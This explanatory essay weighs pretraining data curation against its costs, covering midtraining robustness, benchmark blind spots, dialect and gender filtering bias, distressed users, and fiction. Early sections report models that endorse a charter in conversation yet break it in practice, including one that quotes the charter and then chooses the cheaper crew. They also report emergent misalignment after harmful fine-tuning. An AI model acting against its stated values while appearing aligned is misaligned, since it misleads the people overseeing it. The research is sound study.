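The main objection to curating pretraining data is that developers can reset a model's tone later with far less text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust the effects of chosen examples are. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships, then midtrained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter even when another crew would be cheaper.

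They then trained the model on 8,192 example assignments, in all of which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two motives conflicted in the final test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

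The reversal was hard to detect by talking to the model. Both versions showed about the same knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at similar rates. If emotional training works the same way, an assistant could describe healthy emotional regulation accurately and still express panic during a long task.

Assistant conversations are much less neutral about tone than the first set of ship assignments was about motives, because every example answer has a tone, whether or not its author thought about it. Post-training therefore probably determines most of an assistant's default tone in ordinary chats. Examples from pretraining should matter more in situations that post-training doesn't cover, such as when forty attempts to fix a program have failed.

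Baines and colleagues tested a similar case by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the later examples. Midtraining on the full charter raised the model's compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53%, but a smaller model's only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank in both models when the researchers replaced midtraining documents that demonstrated the two clauses with general descriptions of dispatchers who followed them. This suggests that emotional examples would work better if they showed someone recovering from a setback than if they stated that good assistants are resilient.

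The type of post-training matters too. In another model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the later training used example answers. The gain was only 8 points when the later training instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and the model did not reason in writing first. A version that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Current assistants undergo a great deal of reinforcement learning, so these results are a serious reason to doubt that examples of composure will last. However, the experiments mostly used a single training run per condition and a simple, artificial task.

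Other research on midtraining has had mixed results. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which training on documents about a model's constitution improved its behaviour in new situations, and the effects could persist through reinforcement learning. They also cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the model learned to reason. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which tries to teach models compassion with synthetic documents, also raises the concern that later training will erase the values.

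Ordinary further training seems to do less damage than training that contradicts the examples. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and misalignment rates barely changed. When Minder and colleagues trained their models on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them followed their values less well, but those that had seen comments throughout pretraining still followed them better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training restored most of what the models had lost. Developers might protect an assistant's tone in the same way, by repeating some well-judged emotional conversations whenever they train it on something new.

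Good examples in the pretraining data did not protect models against harmful training. Tice and colleagues trained their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. All of the models began giving extreme answers to unrelated questions, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AI systems throughout pretraining.

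## What curation gains and what it costs

Developers curate pretraining text because curation makes models better for the same amount of computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated the gain. They took a public model recipe and a public training corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on a set of benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model, model improvements had raised compute efficiency 3.7-fold and data improvements 12-fold, so a developer still using the 2019 corpus would need about 12 times as much computation to reach the same score.

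Filtering explains only part of that gain. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens, while the later corpora draw on the whole web and use better text extraction. Patel and Han suggest that data quality may matter less for larger models, which have more capacity to learn from messy text.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than every filtered version, including one that kept 2.1% of the tokens. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better with unfiltered text than with most of the filtered versions.

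The researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic corpus Cosmopedia, and found that training on raw web pages helped models predict even clean, instructive text. They didn't test diaries or forum posts, where training on unfiltered text would probably help more.

However, the advantage appears only with an enormous amount of computation. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl pool would start to beat training on data selected by a standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They extrapolate a long way from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, but the projection suggests developers will have good reason to keep filtering for some years.

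### What the tests leave out

Patel and Han compared their models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss on one fixed text because the models had trained on different corpora. Many developers use similar tests to choose their training data. None of these tests measures whether a model can write a convincing angry letter, so a pipeline tuned on them can discard most angry letters without lowering any score.

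The limited size of the training set makes this worse. Let S be the average test score and wᵢ the share of text type i. Moving a small share Δw from type i to type j changes the score by about

ΔS ≈ (∂S/∂wⱼ − ∂S/∂wᵢ) Δw

If love letters have no effect on the score, replacing them with text that helps even slightly will raise it. Developers who optimise for the score will therefore keep cutting love letters until none are left or some other rule protects them. For example, the data mix that Wettig and colleagues optimised for academic knowledge contained almost no pages about social life.

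The choice of test can also decide which corpus looks best. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of academic knowledge, while DCLM, which has more conversational text, did better on two tests of common sense. The team chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. The academic tests alone would have given them little reason to include DCLM.

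Evidence also suggests that test scores can miss differences in writing quality. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained French and English models on web text selected for clear, coherent writing instead of educational value. One 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1 on six English benchmarks, compared with 77.7 for a similar-sized Olmo 2 model. But Llama 3.3 70B rated the Gaperon model's continuations of new scientific abstracts more highly than Olmo 2's, even though Olmo 2 did better on science questions.

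The team then continued training on a mix that included the benchmarks' own test questions. The English average rose to 74.0, while the quality of the writing fell moderately. Test questions can also enter the training data by accident. Godey and colleagues found that quality classifiers tend to give very high scores to web pages containing leaked test questions, so some of the benchmark gains from filtering may come from keeping more of these pages.

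These results show that benchmarks can miss changes in writing quality, but they don't show that curation reduces emotional range. The judge scored grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style, but not emotion. Because the judge was an assistant model, it may have scored assistant-like prose higher. Gaperon's own filter also selected for correct grammar and useful content, so it probably removed many raw personal posts.

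### People whose speech is filtered

The best-measured drawback of curation is that filters exclude some people's writing because they classify the way it is written as toxic or low-quality. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list disproportionately removed African American English, and that filtering removed many mentions of minority identities.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 12 corpora, using a classifier to find documents in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Its counts imply that C4's word list removed about 37% of these documents, compared with 8% of documents overall. African American Language made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset. Of 16 automated filters, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than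 mainstream white English. However, the classifier is imprecise. Annotators who speak African American Language found features of the variety in fewer than half of the C4 texts they checked.

*The FineWeb Datasets* shows how such filtering changes a model's predictions by comparing the perplexity of a model trained on FineWeb with that of one trained on FineWeb-Edu. In the table, the change in loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the FineWeb-Edu model's perplexity to the FineWeb model's. The tweets come from a collection that researchers sorted by how closely the language matched that of Black or white Americans.

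| Test text | Perplexity, FineWeb | Perplexity, FineWeb-Edu | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints | 32.3 | 23.4 | −0.32 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | +0.08 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +0.23 |
| Tweets, white-aligned | 98.5 | 192.4 | +0.67 |
| Tweets, African American-aligned | 246.9 | 575.1 | +0.85 |

Educational filtering made both groups of tweets much harder to predict, and the increase was about 0.18 larger for African American-aligned tweets. Tweets contain unusual spellings, usernames and links as well as emotion, so the increase is weak evidence about emotion itself. A model that predicts a dialect poorly could plausibly also be worse at telling affection from hostility in it, but perplexity doesn't test this.

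Filters also affect which people the training text mentions. For each filter, Stranisci and Hardmeier broke down the removed mentions by gender and origin, using five samples with about 128,000 mentions each. Their "post-colonial" groups include people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
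|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality, based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed text about women at higher rates than text about men, partly because these filters target sexual content. Among Western women, the filters most often removed text about pornographic actors. A survey of technical reports found few attempts to prevent such imbalances.

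Overall, though, C4's word list reduced women's share of mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filter based on OpenWebText raised their share to 24.7%. The experiment also covers only the people mentioned on pages, not the people who write them. The loss of dialect is probably more serious for emotional register.

### Users in distress

Someone who asks a chatbot for help during a panic attack may type in fragments, skip the punctuation and swear. Some quality filters penalise all of this. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a classifier trained on 25,000 web pages that people had labelled as high, medium or low quality. The labellers were told to rate pages with many missing punctuation marks, poor capitalisation and incomplete sentences as low. They were also told to give that rating to any page containing profanity, however well written.

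Text that passes such a filter would contain fewer messages like the ones distressed users send. Compared with training on FineWeb, training on FineWeb-Edu lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles about self-care from 14.6 to 12.8 but raised it on Reddit posts. A model could therefore become better at predicting advice about distress and worse at predicting what distressed people write. This is only indirect evidence, because most Reddit posts aren't about distress.

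Tests of emotion recognition don't settle the question. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) compared language models' answers with the emotions people had said they felt. Without worked examples, no model got more than 40% right. Results varied considerably between model families, but the families also differ in architecture, size and post-training. RoBERTa, which has only 125 million parameters, performed about as well as GPT-4o, probably because the test involved filling in a missing word, which RoBERTa was trained to do.

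*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) offers only weak evidence that textbook data is linked to low empathy scores. Microsoft's phi-2, trained partly on synthetic text, scored 0 on an empathy questionnaire on which psychology students averaged about 44. But TinyLlama and Mistral-7B, which weren't built around textbook data, also scored 0. A score of 0 may mean only that a model's answers were unusable.

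Data curation could plausibly make models worse at emotional support, but this effect has not been measured. Toxicity filtering makes models worse at recognising hostility, and a similar loss for despair or panic would matter more to people seeking emotional support. To test for it, researchers could give real messages from distressed people to models that differ only in how their training data was curated, and check whether each model identifies the emotion, its cause and any risk of self-harm. They should score the warmth of the reply separately, because a model can reply kindly even when it gets these wrong.

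### Fiction and role-play

Novelists and role-players need characters who can be cruel, jealous or terrified, so a narrow emotional range hurts them most. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) maps storytelling in the 3-trillion-token Dolma corpus and finds it unevenly spread across the sources. It warns that if storytelling is concentrated in sources such as books or Reddit, including less of them could disproportionately reduce a model's exposure to stories, but it doesn't train models to test this.

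The measured effect on books is fairly small. FineWeb-Edu raised loss on them by 0.08, and this figure doesn't separate novels from nonfiction. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, scores on book questions dropped after quality filtering, but this is even weaker evidence.

The most detailed evidence on emotion in fiction suggests that post-training has the larger effect. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of human-written stories to four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, from the base model to the fully post-trained one. A classifier then labelled the emotion in each sentence the models wrote. These are the approximate results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

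| Who wrote the continuation | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Fully post-trained model | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the original authors, while the post-trained model wrote less than half as much. Sadness and warmth changed comparatively little after the first stage of post-training. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity also fell, from above the human level of 41% in the base versions to below it in the post-trained versions.

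Olmo's developers filter its web text, so these results make it unlikely that pretraining filters are the main reason assistants write flat stories. Li and colleagues also cite Hamilton and Mimno, who trace the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text.

The study doesn't show that filtering leaves fiction unharmed, because it includes no base model trained on unfiltered text. It counts emotional sentences but doesn't measure whether readers find them convincing, so a base model could write plenty of conflict badly. The base model also received only the story opening, while the later versions were told to continue it, which may explain part of the first drop.

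Filtering could plausibly make models worse at role-play, but this is even less certain. A villain has to stay menacing over many exchanges, and toxicity filters reduce a base model's hostile output even after hostile openings. However, none of these experiments tested a sustained character.

### Abuse, privacy and a calmer default

Filtering also protects people. Deas and colleagues asked three speakers of African American Language to judge texts from C4. Even among texts that passed the word filter, the speakers judged 28.9% inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both rates were higher without the filter. They also thought that 51% of the texts that passed the filter and contained features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Restoring every deleted page would therefore bring back caricatures of the dialect as well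 as genuine speech.

Deas and colleagues also warn that collecting more of a community's language without its consent could compromise its members' privacy. The same concern applies to diaries and posts about illness or divorce, whose writers may not expect a model to learn from them. Developers could commission or license such writing, but they would get much less text than the web supplies.

These arguments justify some filtering, but not relying on quality filters for protection. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the filter based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. FineWeb-Edu is similarly indiscriminate, making both abusive and ordinary informal writing harder to predict. It raised perplexity by 14% to 32% on a set of misogynistic forums and by 25% on ordinary Reddit posts.

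Developers may also be able to restore some emotional range later. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes continued pretraining on 150 books, chosen evenly across genres, to make a model's stories more varied. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, in another study cited by Li and colleagues, report that fine-tuning on high-quality books can produce expert-level writing. Books can supply literary grief and rage, but they are less likely to restore how people express these feelings in text messages or in dialects that are rare in print. Developers may also find an emotion harder to control later if it is too rare in the pretraining data.

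The best argument for accepting a narrower default tone is that many users may prefer it. A frightened person probably doesn't want a frightened reply. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. They also cite research on the barriers these users face when language technology doesn't understand African American Language. Users may therefore want a model to understand how they speak without imitating it, and the same could be true of anger or panic.

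But developers don't need to remove emotional writing from pretraining data to get a calm assistant. In the Olmo comparison, post-training alone sharply reduced conflict in the model's stories. The need for calm is therefore a better reason to shape the assistant's replies in post-training than to filter out writing by angry or frightened people. The case for filtering is stronger for base models that people use without post-training, since nothing later would moderate their tone.
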